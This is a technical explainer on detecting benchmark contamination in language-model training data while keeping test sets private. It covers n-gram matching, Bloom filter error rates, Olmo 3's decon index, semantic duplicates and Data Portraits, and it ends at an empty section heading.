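# Checking training data for benchmark items without releasing the test set: Bloom filters, accumulators and private matching

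## How a contamination check works and what a Bloom filter stores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Each question or task, together with its answer, is called an item. The model learns from a training corpus, which now often contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it copied from the web. Contamination occurs when the corpus includes benchmark items or close versions of them. The model can then score well by recall, and the score no longer measures the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

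Contamination can have a large effect on benchmark scores. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) searched the corpora behind two families of 2023 models for text from 13 benchmarks. They compared each model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the items with no meaningful overlap. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 25% on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The comparison is correlational, and overlapping items may be easier, but gains of that size make an unchecked score hard to interpret.

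A contamination check compares the training corpus with the test items, and usually no single party has both. The lab owns the corpus and the model, but handing over the corpus would give away a trade secret and perhaps text that the lab has no right to redistribute. The evaluator owns a private test set, and handing over the items would create the kind of copy that contaminates later models. Even a private test set can be contaminated, because question writers borrow wording from web pages, files leak, and running the test on the lab's own servers shows the lab the questions.

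Some contamination checks look for signs of memorisation in the model instead of searching the training data. Singh and colleagues judged in 2024 that such methods did not detect contamination accurately. Developers have kept working on them, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, still combines one with a search of the training data.

### Matching n-grams

Most searches split both texts into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, words or characters, and look for n-grams that occur in both. With n = 3 words, the sentence "A train leaves Oslo at noon" contains four 3-grams: "a train leaves", "train leaves oslo", "leaves oslo at" and "oslo at noon". A text of L tokens has L − n + 1 n-grams.

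The example has already been lower-cased, which is a simple form of normalisation. The pipeline in *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, also unifies Unicode variants, splits the text into tokens and drops common words such as "the". It removes exam boilerplate and discards any n-gram that occurs in both a benchmark's public training questions and its test questions. Both parties to a check have to normalise text in exactly the same way, especially when they compare hashes instead of text, because changing a single character produces an unrelated hash.

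The choice of n is a trade-off. Short n-grams are often stock phrases, as *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) points out, and they appear in many texts. Long ones miss copies with small edits. Many developers use 13, but Singh and colleagues found that a smaller n was better for nearly every benchmark they studied. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 33.8% of the items showed some overlap with the Llama corpus at n = 10 and 67.9% at n = 8, and the extra items were associated with higher scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, uses 8-token n-grams for questions.

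The stride is the distance between the starting points of successive n-grams. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents for terminal work, uses a 13-token window at stride 1, so it tests every position. A longer stride saves space and time but can miss short overlaps. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) notes that if one side stores only non-overlapping n-grams, at stride n, a shared passage must be at least 2n − 1 tokens long to be certain to contain a stored one. For 13-grams, that is 25 tokens. The tool behind *Olmo 3* (2025) first samples at a stride, then looks closely only where it finds a match.

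The check also needs a threshold for how much overlap counts as contamination. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, uses the strictest rule, which removes any document that shares even one 13-gram with the test data. This removed 579 generated books, about 0.07% of the corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a much looser check, which removes a training document only if its 13-gram Jaccard similarity with a test document exceeds 0.8. (Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct n-grams the two documents share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either.) This rule mainly catches documents that were copied whole. For example, a 2,000-token web page that quotes a 100-token question in full would score only about 0.04.

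Singh and colleagues got the best results by scoring each item on its longest single match, measured as a share of the item. Adding up all the matches lets short phrases from unrelated documents accumulate. For example, "a mosaic with chips of" is a fragment of a mathematics problem but is also ordinary English. The longest-match score picked out items with a significant gain in 54 model–benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for the three older scores they tried.

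None of these rules detects paraphrases or translations. To find paraphrases, the Nemotron developers shortlist candidates by shared n-grams and similarity of meaning, then have a language model judge each pair. This works because the model can read both texts, so the method has no direct counterpart when one side holds only hashes.

### Detecting and removing

When a check finds matches, the evaluator can recompute the model's score without the flagged items, or the lab can delete the matching documents before training, which is called decontamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does both. It re-scores its models without the items that share a 13-gram with the corpus, then removes every matching row (0.13% of 630 million) and trains the models again from scratch.

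*K2-Horizon* reports a full-scale removal in which the developers found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents and deleted those documents whole. Work on a further 8,462 documents in two datasets was still in progress at the time of writing. Two related multiple-choice exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches in the finished part.

When the test set is private, the evaluator needs only a list of flagged items to re-score a model, and doesn't have to share that list with the lab. To delete matching documents, however, the lab must know which ones they are, and those documents reveal roughly what the test items contain.

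### A Bloom filter by hand

A hash function turns a string of any length into a number. The same string always gives the same number, and similar strings give unrelated numbers. A Bloom filter uses several hash functions to record a set in an array of bits without storing the elements themselves. In the standard description, from Broder and Mitzenmacher's *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, the array has m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions each map an element to one of the m positions. Inserting an element sets the bits at its k positions to 1. Testing a string means computing its k positions and checking whether the bits there are all 1.

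Take 16 bits, numbered 0 to 15, and two hash functions. Suppose they send the four n-grams of the Oslo sentence to these positions:

| n-gram | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|
| a train leaves | 2 | 11 |
| train leaves oslo | 5 | 14 |
| leaves oslo at | 11 | 7 |
| oslo at noon | 0 | 5 |

Positions 5 and 11 each come up twice, but setting a bit to 1 again doesn't change it. The array is now 1010 0101 0001 0010, with six bits set to 1.

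If "a bus leaves" hashes to positions 3 and 11, the phrase is certainly not in the set, because bit 3 is 0 and inserting the phrase would have set it to 1. Testing "leaves oslo at", which was inserted, finds 1s at positions 11 and 7. But if "the ship sank" hashes to positions 2 and 14, the filter returns "yes" even though nobody inserted that phrase, because both bits are already 1, one set by "a train leaves" and the other by "train leaves oslo". Because of false positives like this one, a "yes" means only that the phrase may be in the set, but a Bloom filter never returns "no" for a phrase that was inserted.

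The false positive rate, ε, is the probability that the filter returns yes for a string outside the set. In the toy filter, both bits checked for a random string are 1 with probability (6/16)², or about 14%.

### The formulas

Inserting n elements means choosing a position kn times. A given bit escapes all of those choices with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is close to e^(−kn/m). A false positive needs all k of its bits to be 1, so

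ε ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

For the toy filter, with m = 16, n = 4 and k = 2, the formula gives 15%, close to the 14% counted directly. In general, the formula slightly underestimates the false-positive rate because it treats the bits as independent, but the error is negligible except in tiny arrays.

More hash functions make each test stricter but also fill the array faster. The best compromise is k = (m/n) ln 2, at which point about half of the bits are 1. Each look-up then has an even chance of hitting a 1 by accident, so ε = 2^(−k), and solving for the size gives

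m/n = 1.44 · log₂(1/ε) bits per element.

A Bloom filter's size doesn't depend on the length of its elements, so a 13-gram takes as much room as a whole book. Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes another 4.8 bits per element. Even a large k requires little hashing. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher showed in *Building a Better Bloom Filter* that two hash functions, combined as h₁ + i·h₂ for successive values of i, can replace all k without increasing the asymptotic error rate.

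### A test set of 1,000 items

This example assumes a private test set of 1,000 items, each 100 tokens long. At stride 1, each item has 100 − 13 + 1 = 88 thirteen-grams, for a total of 88,000. The example also assumes that the corpus has 10^13 positions where a 13-gram can start, which is realistic because four of the K2-Horizon models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

| False positive rate | Bits per n-gram | Hash functions | Filter size | Expected false hits in the scan |
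|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 14.4 | 10 | about 160 kB | 10^10 |
| 10^-6 | 28.8 | 20 | about 320 kB | 10^7 |
| 10^-12 | 57.5 | 40 | about 630 kB | 10 |

An error rate of one in a thousand is too high to be useful for this job. If 50 of the items occurred once each in the corpus, they would produce 4,400 true hits among ten billion false ones. At an error rate of 10^-12, there are about ten false hits, few enough for a person to read, and the filter is still smaller than a typical photograph. The lower rate hardly slows the check, because half of the bits are 0 and a test of an unrelated string therefore stops after two look-ups on average, however large k is.

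At this error rate, though, the filter is not especially compact. A plain list of 64-bit hashes of the same 88,000 n-grams would take about 700 kB and produce even fewer errors. Saving space is therefore a weak reason to choose a Bloom filter for a small test set, but a stronger one when the filter has to store a corpus.

The other way to reduce false hits is to keep the small filter and require several matches in a row. Suppose a passage counts only if four successive 13-grams all match. Neighbouring 13-grams share twelve tokens, but their hashes are unrelated, so the chance of four accidental hits in a row is about (10^-3)^4 = 10^-12. The 160 kB filter then yields about ten false alarms, the same as the 630 kB one, but the check can no longer detect overlaps shorter than 16 tokens. Marone and Van Durme rely on the same exponential decline in false hits when they chain matches together.

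A threshold on the share of matching n-grams has a similar effect. *DataComp-LM* (2024) gives an example from deduplication, where a Bloom filter finds repeated text within a corpus and no benchmark is involved. A document has 100 n-grams, 60 of them seen before, and is removed only if more than 80% match. At ε = 0.01, the paper puts the chance of a wrong removal below 10^-8. The probability is in fact around 10^-29, because at least 20 of the 40 unseen n-grams would have to be false positives at once.

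All of these figures are averages over unrelated strings, but web text contains many repeated strings. A string that causes a false positive in a given filter will do so every time, so if a cookie notice causes one, every copy of it in the corpus adds a hit. Rebuilding the filter with different hash functions will nearly always remove that false positive.

### Plain and keyed hashes

Anyone can compute a plain hash, so anyone who holds a filter built with one can test any string against it. They can guess at test items as many times as they like without the evaluator seeing, which is known as offline guessing. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, so someone who has the filter but not the key cannot work out which bits to check.

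Keying the hash still leaves a dilemma, because a lab that has the filter but not the key cannot scan its own corpus. It would have to send its n-grams to the evaluator for hashing, which exposes the corpus, or obtain the key, after which the hash protects the test set from the lab no better than an unkeyed one. Avoiding both problems requires a protocol in which the two sides compute the keyed hash jointly.

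The definition of a Bloom filter does not require it to hide the set it stores. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, formally defines the filter by two conditions: it answers yes with probability 1 for every element of the set, and with probability at most ε for any other element. Tirmazi cites several attacks that recover a filter's contents with high probability from its bits, and notes that one proposal built on keyed functions gives no meaningful privacy when the stored elements are easy to predict.

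The error rate ε holds only for strings chosen without regard to the filter. An opponent who can query the filter and adapt may find false positives more often than ε suggests, which matters when one side would gain from a wrong answer. Naor and Yogev designed a filter around a keyed permutation to keep the opponent's chance of naming a new false positive at about ε, even after many queries. Tirmazi proved that adding a keyed function to a standard Bloom filter fails a stricter test, in which the opponent can choose to bet only when the odds look good.

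### Two directions and four questions

Either party can build a filter and send it to the other. The evaluator can build one from the test set and send it to the lab, which checks its corpus against it. The table above covers this case, in which the file is small but the number of queries is so large that ε must be tiny. The lab learns which of its passages match and can delete them, but a Bloom filter does not record which test item caused a match.

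The lab can instead build a filter from the corpus and send it to the evaluator, who runs the items through it. The stored set is then huge and the queries are few. Storing 10^13 n-grams at ε = 10^-3 takes about 18 TB, or 1.4 TB at stride 13, and lower error rates need considerably more memory. *DataComp-LM* calculates that a rate of 10^-12 would need 6.5 TB of memory for its own data. A rate of 10^-3 is more workable in this direction because the evaluator makes only 88,000 queries. The evaluator expects 88 false hits, which would wrongly flag about 84 of the 1,000 items if one hit were enough. Requiring two hits 13 tokens apart brings the expected number of wrongly flagged items below 0.1. The evaluator learns which items match, but not where in the corpus, and can drop them from the score without showing them to the lab.

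Bloom filters are only one way to make the comparison. Whatever the method, four questions bring out what it asks of each side:

1. **What does the lab learn about the items?** This ranges from nothing, through a filter open to guessing, to the full text.
2. **What does the evaluator learn about the corpus?** A corpus filter with plain hashes lets its holder look up any text at all, including a novel or a private letter.
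3. **What does the result reveal?** Even a protocol that leaks nothing along the way ends in an output. If the evaluator learns that a particular item matched, it has learned a passage of the corpus. A bare count gives away less, but if the evaluator can repeat the check with one item left out, the difference between the two counts exposes that item.
4. **Can either side cheat?** The lab can run the check on a cleaner corpus than the one it trained on. The evaluator can slip in strings that belong to no benchmark in order to probe the corpus. Accumulators, short cryptographic commitments to a set, are one way of holding a party to the data it declared.

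The simplest arrangement does badly on most of them. The evaluator gives the lab the items as plain text, and the lab searches its corpus and reports back. The lab learns every item, the evaluator learns only what the lab chooses to report, and nothing shows that the report covers the corpus used to train the model. Developers of open models still work in much this way because the benchmarks they scan for are already public.

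## Olmo 3: scanning a corpus with the test set in hand

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes its Olmo models and their training data. Its developers search that data using the plain text of the benchmark items, and anyone can repeat the search. Olmo 3 is a useful baseline for private checks because it shows how much a search finds and misses when neither the training data nor the test set is secret.

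### From a Bloom filter to an index

The institute used a Bloom filter for Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models. The program, *The big friendly filter*, is mainly a deduplication tool. It compares each document with the n-grams already in the filter, then adds the document's own. To decontaminate a corpus, the developer runs the program twice. The first run adds the test set's n-grams to the filter, with the removal threshold set so high that nothing is removed. The second run checks the corpus with updates switched off. If updates stayed on, a phrase from one web page would count as a match in every later page that used it.

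The program calculates the filter's settings from the developer's estimate of how many n-grams it will hold, and nobody can change them later. The instructions advise estimating high, and the formulas for Bloom filters show why. A filter designed for an error rate of one in a million uses 20 hash functions. If it receives twice the planned number of n-grams, three-quarters of its bits become 1 and the error rate rises to 0.75^20, about one in 300. If it receives half the planned number, the rate falls to about two in 100 billion.

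A match in this filter shows only that some benchmark probably contains the phrase. It doesn't identify the item, so the developer can't easily tell a leaked question from a stock phrase. For Olmo 3, the institute wrote a new tool called decon, which uses an inverted index: a table that lists, for each n-gram, the benchmark items that contain it. The search described in *Olmo 3* has five steps:

1. Decon splits each item into a question, an answer and a passage, where the item has them, and builds the index from hashes of their n-grams.
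2. It moves through each training document at a fixed stride and looks up the n-gram at each stop. Most look-ups find nothing.
3. After a hit, it moves outwards in both directions, one token at a time, and keeps a list of the items that match. It drops an item from the list after 11 misses.
4. It scores the overlap between the document and each item that matched.
5. If a score reaches the threshold, it marks the document as contaminated.

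Decon can recognise edited copies because it allows some misses. With 5-token n-grams, the tool's default, changing one token breaks up to five n-grams. A copy with two isolated changes therefore produces ten misses and stays on the list. Some n-grams are so common that a hit means little. When decon hits one of these, it keeps moving forward one token at a time and expands only if it reaches a rarer match.

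### How decon scores a match

The score gives more weight to rare n-grams. Each n-gram x has a weight idf(x), its inverse document frequency, which is lower the more benchmark items contain it. The overlap is the matched share of the item's total weight:

O = (sum of idf over the item's n-grams that the document contains) / (sum of idf over all the item's n-grams).

Suppose a question has three rare n-grams with a weight of 5 each and one common n-gram, from "which of the following", with a weight of 1. A document that contains only the three rare ones scores 15/16, or 0.94. A document that contains the common one and two rare ones scores 11/16, or 0.69, although it also matches three of the four.

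Decon then combines the scores for the parts of the item. If the item has a question and an answer, the question counts for 0.75 and the answer for 0.25. If it also has a passage, the question counts for 0.7, the answer for 0.2 and the passage for 0.1. When there is no passage, a page that copies the question in full but not the answer scores 0.75, just below the default threshold of 0.8, so a developer has to lower the threshold to catch such pages.

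Matching a short question is weaker evidence because many people might write the same one. When a question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, decon moves part of its weight to the answer. With eight n-grams, for example, the question's weight drops from 0.75 to 0.525 and the answer's rises to 0.475. The tool also requires the answer to appear near the question.

All this takes little computing time. In the example published with AllenAI's *Decon*, the tool builds its index in 39 seconds, then scans 30 GB of web text, about 5.2 million documents, in under three minutes. At that speed, a single machine would need about 40 hours to scan Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token pretraining corpus, assuming four bytes of text per token. The example scan finds 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents. One of these documents is a page of physics exam questions that repeats, word for word, a benchmark question about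 a silvered lens.

For the base model, however, the Olmo team concentrated on two smaller datasets used later in training. One was the 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage that uses selected text to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. The other was the data that teaches the model to handle long documents. The team cites evidence that models memorise most near the end of training. This priority is reasonable, but it does not establish how many benchmark items the main corpus contains.

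### Benchmarks the scan missed

The first version of decon failed on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. It left copies of SQuAD v2 in the data because of a preprocessing mistake, and it mishandled DROP, whose items pair a long passage with a short question. The team fixed both problems by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. The team also made matching more precise for multiple-choice tests by using the full text of the answer, since a letter from A to D matches almost any text.

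Failures of this kind are hard to notice because a wrongly indexed benchmark produces few matches, just like one that never leaked. The Olmo developers could compare the items with the documents and see that something was wrong. In a private check, where each side sees only its own data, they would have had only a reassuringly low count. One remedy is to plant a few known copies of benchmark items in the corpus beforehand and confirm that the check finds them.

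With the corrected tool, the team found that most of the contamination came from existing datasets, including Flan, a collection of instructions built from benchmarks. Some datasets contained complete validation or test splits, with template text inserted between the fields. The team removed more than 60,000 examples for DROP alone. Most came from DROP's public training questions, which the team also removed because it sometimes evaluates on them.

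The team then repeated the 100-billion-token midtraining run with the contaminated data left in. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, were substantially higher than in the clean run. Part of that difference may be legitimate learning, because the clean data also lacked the training questions. Contamination did not raise scores on other benchmarks. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked, yet the model trained on clean data did better on it. The developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same pattern and attribute it to the leaked copies having a different format from the test. A match is therefore a reason to re-score a model, but it doesn't prove the score was too high.

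### What an index offers that a Bloom filter can't

A Bloom filter can hold the same n-grams as decon's index in less space, but it doesn't record which item each n-gram came from. A program using the filter therefore can't determine whether successive hits belong to the same question, how much of the question they cover or whether the right answer is nearby. It can count consecutive hits, but those hits may come from several items.

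The index also lets developers use decon's review command to filter the matches by benchmark and score and read each one beside the training text. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-language models, shows how much review can change the result. The scan of the main training data matched 111,089 documents. The developers kept 95,400 because they matched only text that appears in thousands of documents, such as Quranic verses, sayings of the Prophet and standard instructions. One such passage matched 11,485 documents. The developers removed the other 15,689, about 0.01% of the data.

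The unreviewed count was therefore seven times too high. The verses are in both the benchmarks and the corpus, so every match was real and a lower false positive rate would not have helped. The idf weights did not solve the problem either, because they depend on how often a phrase occurs in the benchmarks, not in the corpus. In a private check, the evaluator could remove well-known quotations from the list before the comparison, but would have to guess which passages the corpus repeats.

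These advantages depend on giving the lab the full test set, because Decon's reference files contain the questions and answers in plain text. Sending only the hashed index would be little better, because the lab could still guess phrases offline and check them against the index, and could also confirm which phrases belong to the same item.

### Strides, thresholds and review in 2026

The Jais developers also worked out when sampling at a stride is safe. A passage of ℓ tokens contains ℓ − n + 1 n-grams. If the tool tests every m-th position, at least one test is certain to fall on the passage only when

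m ≤ ℓ − n + 1.

The shortest passage in the index limits the stride. With 8-token n-grams, the developers found that 3 was the largest stride that would not miss any passage, which implies a shortest passage of 10 tokens. Decon's default stride of 10 is only sure to catch passages of at least 17 tokens, and 7.61% of their benchmark entries were at risk of being too short. A 12-token question has five 8-grams, so a stride of 10 finds a given copy only half the time. When the stride m equals n, the minimum length is 2n − 1 tokens, the same as the rule for non-overlapping n-grams.

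The rule applies only to exact copies. A 10-token question has three 8-grams, and all of them include its middle six tokens, so changing any one of those tokens leaves no 8-gram that matches. How much text an 8-gram covers depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The Jais tokeniser uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, but a common English-oriented one uses 4.17, so its 8-grams would cover less than two words.

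*K2-Horizon* describes a wider scan with the same tool. Its developers raised the n-gram length from 5 to 8 tokens and the threshold to 0.85, and scanned their training data for 208 benchmarks. The highest contamination rate in any dataset was 0.026% of documents, in a collection of instruction-style reasoning data. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, the rate was 0.01% or lower. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches they removed were nearly exact, scoring at least 0.95.

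However, the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. Anyone who later tests the models on another benchmark can't assume that its items are absent from the training data. Evaluators with a private test are in a worse position, because the lab can't scan for the items or remove them.

Neither scan can find a paraphrase or a translation, a limitation noted in both reports. The gap is large for Jais 3, because translated and synthetic Arabic text makes up about 38% of its main training run. If an English source document contained a benchmark question, the document's Arabic translation would share no n-grams with that question.

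Some developers therefore add a search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An earlier Allen Institute toolkit, which *Optimsyn* (2026) uses to clean its data, can search by 5-gram or for the nearest vectors. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes a similar two-stage check. The first stage flags benchmark samples if more than half of their tokens match a training passage, and the second looks up each sample by meaning.

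Two different questions on the same subject can also have similar vectors, so a person or a language model still has to read the candidates.

### The case for publishing overlap statistics

Outsiders can't scan the data of closed models, so they depend on what the labs disclose. Anthropic described its decontamination method for Claude Opus 4.5 in the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, in November 2025. OpenAI has described the methods it used for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues reproduced all three methods on open data in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). Outsiders can test a method this way once a lab describes it, but they can't learn from the description how many items the lab found in its own corpus.

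Publishing the overlap would fill part of that gap and take little extra work, since the lab already runs the scan. For a public benchmark, the counts would also reveal little about the corpus. The most useful figures are the share of test items with a match and the model's scores with and without those items. Developers often report the share of contaminated documents, which can be misleading. If each of 1,000 test items appeared once in a corpus of ten billion documents, 0.00001% of the documents would match, but the whole test would have leaked. *K2-Horizon* lists 5,218 matches with GSM8K in 966 documents, which could be many copies of a few problems or a few copies of many problems.

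A reader also needs to know the n-gram length, the stride, the threshold, which stages of training the lab scanned and whether anyone reviewed the matches. Review made a sevenfold difference for Jais 3, which is larger than most differences one might want to compare between labs.

One objection is that nobody outside the lab can verify the figures, which could come from a cleaner corpus than the one the model trained on. Another is that publishing can make honest developers look worse than those who publish nothing. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the contamination only because its developers had released the data. But this second problem would shrink if more labs published, and even unverified figures, if published with their settings, give outsiders something specific to question.

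### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for soft contamination, which word matching misses. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if it sets the same task, sets a broader task that includes it, or supplies the idea needed for the solution. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The corpus contains a function that does the same job with different code and variable names.

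They embedded all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total. For each test item, they took up to 100 of the closest candidates from each of five datasets and had a language model judge which were duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. In 190 pairs they labelled by hand, that judge missed 30% of the CodeForces cases in which one task included the other.

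False matches also add up, because an item counts as contaminated if the judges accept any one of its candidates. With 100 candidates and a 1% error rate, 63% of clean items would get at least one false match. Judging by the hand-labelled pairs, the first judge's error rate was at most 5.5%, and the second judge must have lowered it by an unknown amount. Counting only each item's closest match reduces this problem, and gives about 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces. The MBPP result is therefore solid, while the CodeForces figure depends more on the judges.

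The definition is also broad. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programmer who practised it before a test would not be cheating. The finding is more worrying if the benchmark is meant to test how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows the share of pairs each method removed.

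| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| OpenAI's 50-character match for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| OpenAI's 13-gram overlap for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The low figures are expected, since the developers designed these methods to find copied text. Adjusting the n-gram length or the threshold won't solve the problem, because even all the methods together left about nine-tenths of the CodeForces pairs in place.

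The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which word matching should have caught. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports results. For puzzles on grids of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the test probably explains the rise. The Olmo team has since corrected the data. As with SQuAD v2 and DROP, a good matching method was available but had not kept this benchmark out of this dataset.

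### How much duplicates raise a score

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half. They tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long stories. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

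| Benchmark and training data | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same logic | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

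The results differ between benchmarks. On MuSR, rewritten mysteries helped as much as exact copies, and the model improved just as much on mysteries it had not trained on. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases had almost no effect. On MBPP, duplicates also improved the model's score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, which looks more like a real gain in skill than an inflated score. Training on texts that were close in meaning but not duplicates gave no substantial gain on any of the three benchmarks and lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points, so similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains.

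The control for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it, so the model's score might not rise even if its reasoning had improved.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic share of duplicates. In the MBPP search, about 4 training examples in 10,000 were duplicates of any given item, so they mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 examples. This raised accuracy on the other 125 items by about 10 to 11 points in each of three models, compared with training on clean data. For Olmo 3, the difference was partly because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training.

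The number of duplicates is realistic for a single item but probably too high for the benchmark as a whole. Because all 125 items had their own duplicates, mysteries made up 5% of the training set. In ordinary data, one example can duplicate several similar exercises at once, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that a modest number of rewritten items can raise a score, but it doesn't measure how much such items contributed to Olmo 3's own scores.

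If training on some test items also improves performance on the rest, as the gain on the other half of the test suggests, a score recomputed without the flagged items is still too high. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, since a gain on only one of them suggests that the model has learned that test rather than the skill it is meant to measure.

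### Why n-gram overlap doesn't define training exposure

Checks based on n-grams often treat a text as part of the training data if the corpus contains enough of its n-grams. This definition produces both false positives and false negatives. Jais 3's scan matched tens of thousands of documents that revealed nothing about the test, while the MuSR experiments produced large gains from stories with new wording.

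The definition is also easy to evade. Someone could cut a 100-token question into overlapping 12-token pieces and put each piece in a separate document. The corpus would contain none of the question's 13-grams, but the pieces would overlap enough to reconstruct the question. Checking for shorter n-grams would catch these pieces, but someone could then use even shorter ones. A private protocol that computes n-gram overlap exactly still has all of these weaknesses.

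### What a private check would need to catch paraphrases

Comparing hashes can't match a paraphrase to its original, and hashing the embedding vectors doesn't help, because vectors that differ even slightly have unrelated hashes. The two sides would instead have to compute how close their vectors are without revealing them.

The first step raises no privacy problem, because the lab can embed its own corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 GB. Since nearly all of that was a 1% sample of the pretraining data, embedding the full corpus would take roughly 1,600 processor-days. The cluster that trained Olmo 3 had 1,024 of the same processors and could finish in under two days, whereas training the base model took about 47 days.

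The second step is to find the nearest training passages for each private item. The evaluator can't send the lab the items' vectors, because they encode the questions' meaning. The lab could see what a question was about by looking up the closest passages in its own corpus. The comparison therefore needs a cryptographic protocol or a machine that neither side can look into, and it has to cover billions of passages.

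Finally, the search needs a judge to decide which candidates are duplicates. In the Olmo 3 search, only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction) were duplicates, so a threshold alone would wrongly flag many items. With 100 candidates for each of 1,000 items, the judge would have to read 100,000 pairs. A language model could do this easily, but it would need both texts in plain form, which is a reason to run it inside sealed hardware. A smaller model might make the task easier, and Spiesberger and colleagues have trained first classifiers to recognise semantic duplicates.

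## Data Portraits: publishing a filter of the corpus

Exact copies are much easier to check for in private than paraphrases. If the lab gives the evaluator a file containing a Bloom filter of its corpus, the evaluator can look up the test items on its own computer, and the lab learns neither what the items are nor which ones matched. Marone and Van Durme call such a file a Data Portrait. They built two and urged developers of large models to publish their own.

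Data Portraits is meant for three groups of users: researchers looking for leaked test sets, writers and programmers who want to know whether a corpus contains their work, and people who want to know whether a model's output copies an existing text. A filter that serves the first group also serves the other two, which affects whether a lab will want to publish it.

### Tiles, windows and chains

A filter of every n-gram in a corpus would be very large, so Marone and Van Durme cut each document into non-overlapping n-grams, called tiles, and store only those. To check a text, they slide a window of the same length along it one character at a time and look up the n-gram at each position.

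The Oslo sentence from earlier shows how this works and where it fails. With the spaces removed and tiles of five letters, it divides like this:

| Letters 1–5 | Letters 6–10 | Letters 11–15 | Letters 16–20 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| atrai | nleav | esosl | oatno | on |

The five-letter word "train" is in the sentence, but it crosses the boundary between the first two tiles, so looking it up finds nothing. Looking up the eight letters "leavesos" also finds nothing, because none of their four windows ("leave", "eaves", "aveso" and "vesos") is a tile. Adding the next letter gives a fifth window, "esosl", which matches the third tile.

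If tiles are n characters long, a copied passage is certain to contain a whole tile once it reaches 2n − 1 characters, which is nine letters for n = 5. The real portraits use 50-character tiles, so the guarantee starts at 99 characters, or about 17 English words. A passage of N characters has N − n + 1 windows of tile length, and each has a 1 in n chance of lining up with a tile, so the expected number of hits is (N − n + 1)/n, or about seven for a 400-character question.

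The evaluator can join hits exactly n characters apart into a chain. With n = 5, a lookup of "trainleavesosloatnoon" matches the consecutive windows "nleav", "esosl" and "oatno", so the evaluator infers that the corpus contains "nleavesosloatno". The letters at either end stay unconfirmed because the query contains only part of their tiles.

Marone and Van Durme chose 50 characters partly because passages of that length are distinctive. In a large sample of the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of text for training language models, only about 1.6% of 50-character strings also occurred elsewhere in the sample. The share was 7.5% for 25-character strings and 79% for 10-character strings.

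As with decon's stride, the guarantee covers only exact copies: changing every fiftieth character of a question leaves no window intact.

### What the first portraits found

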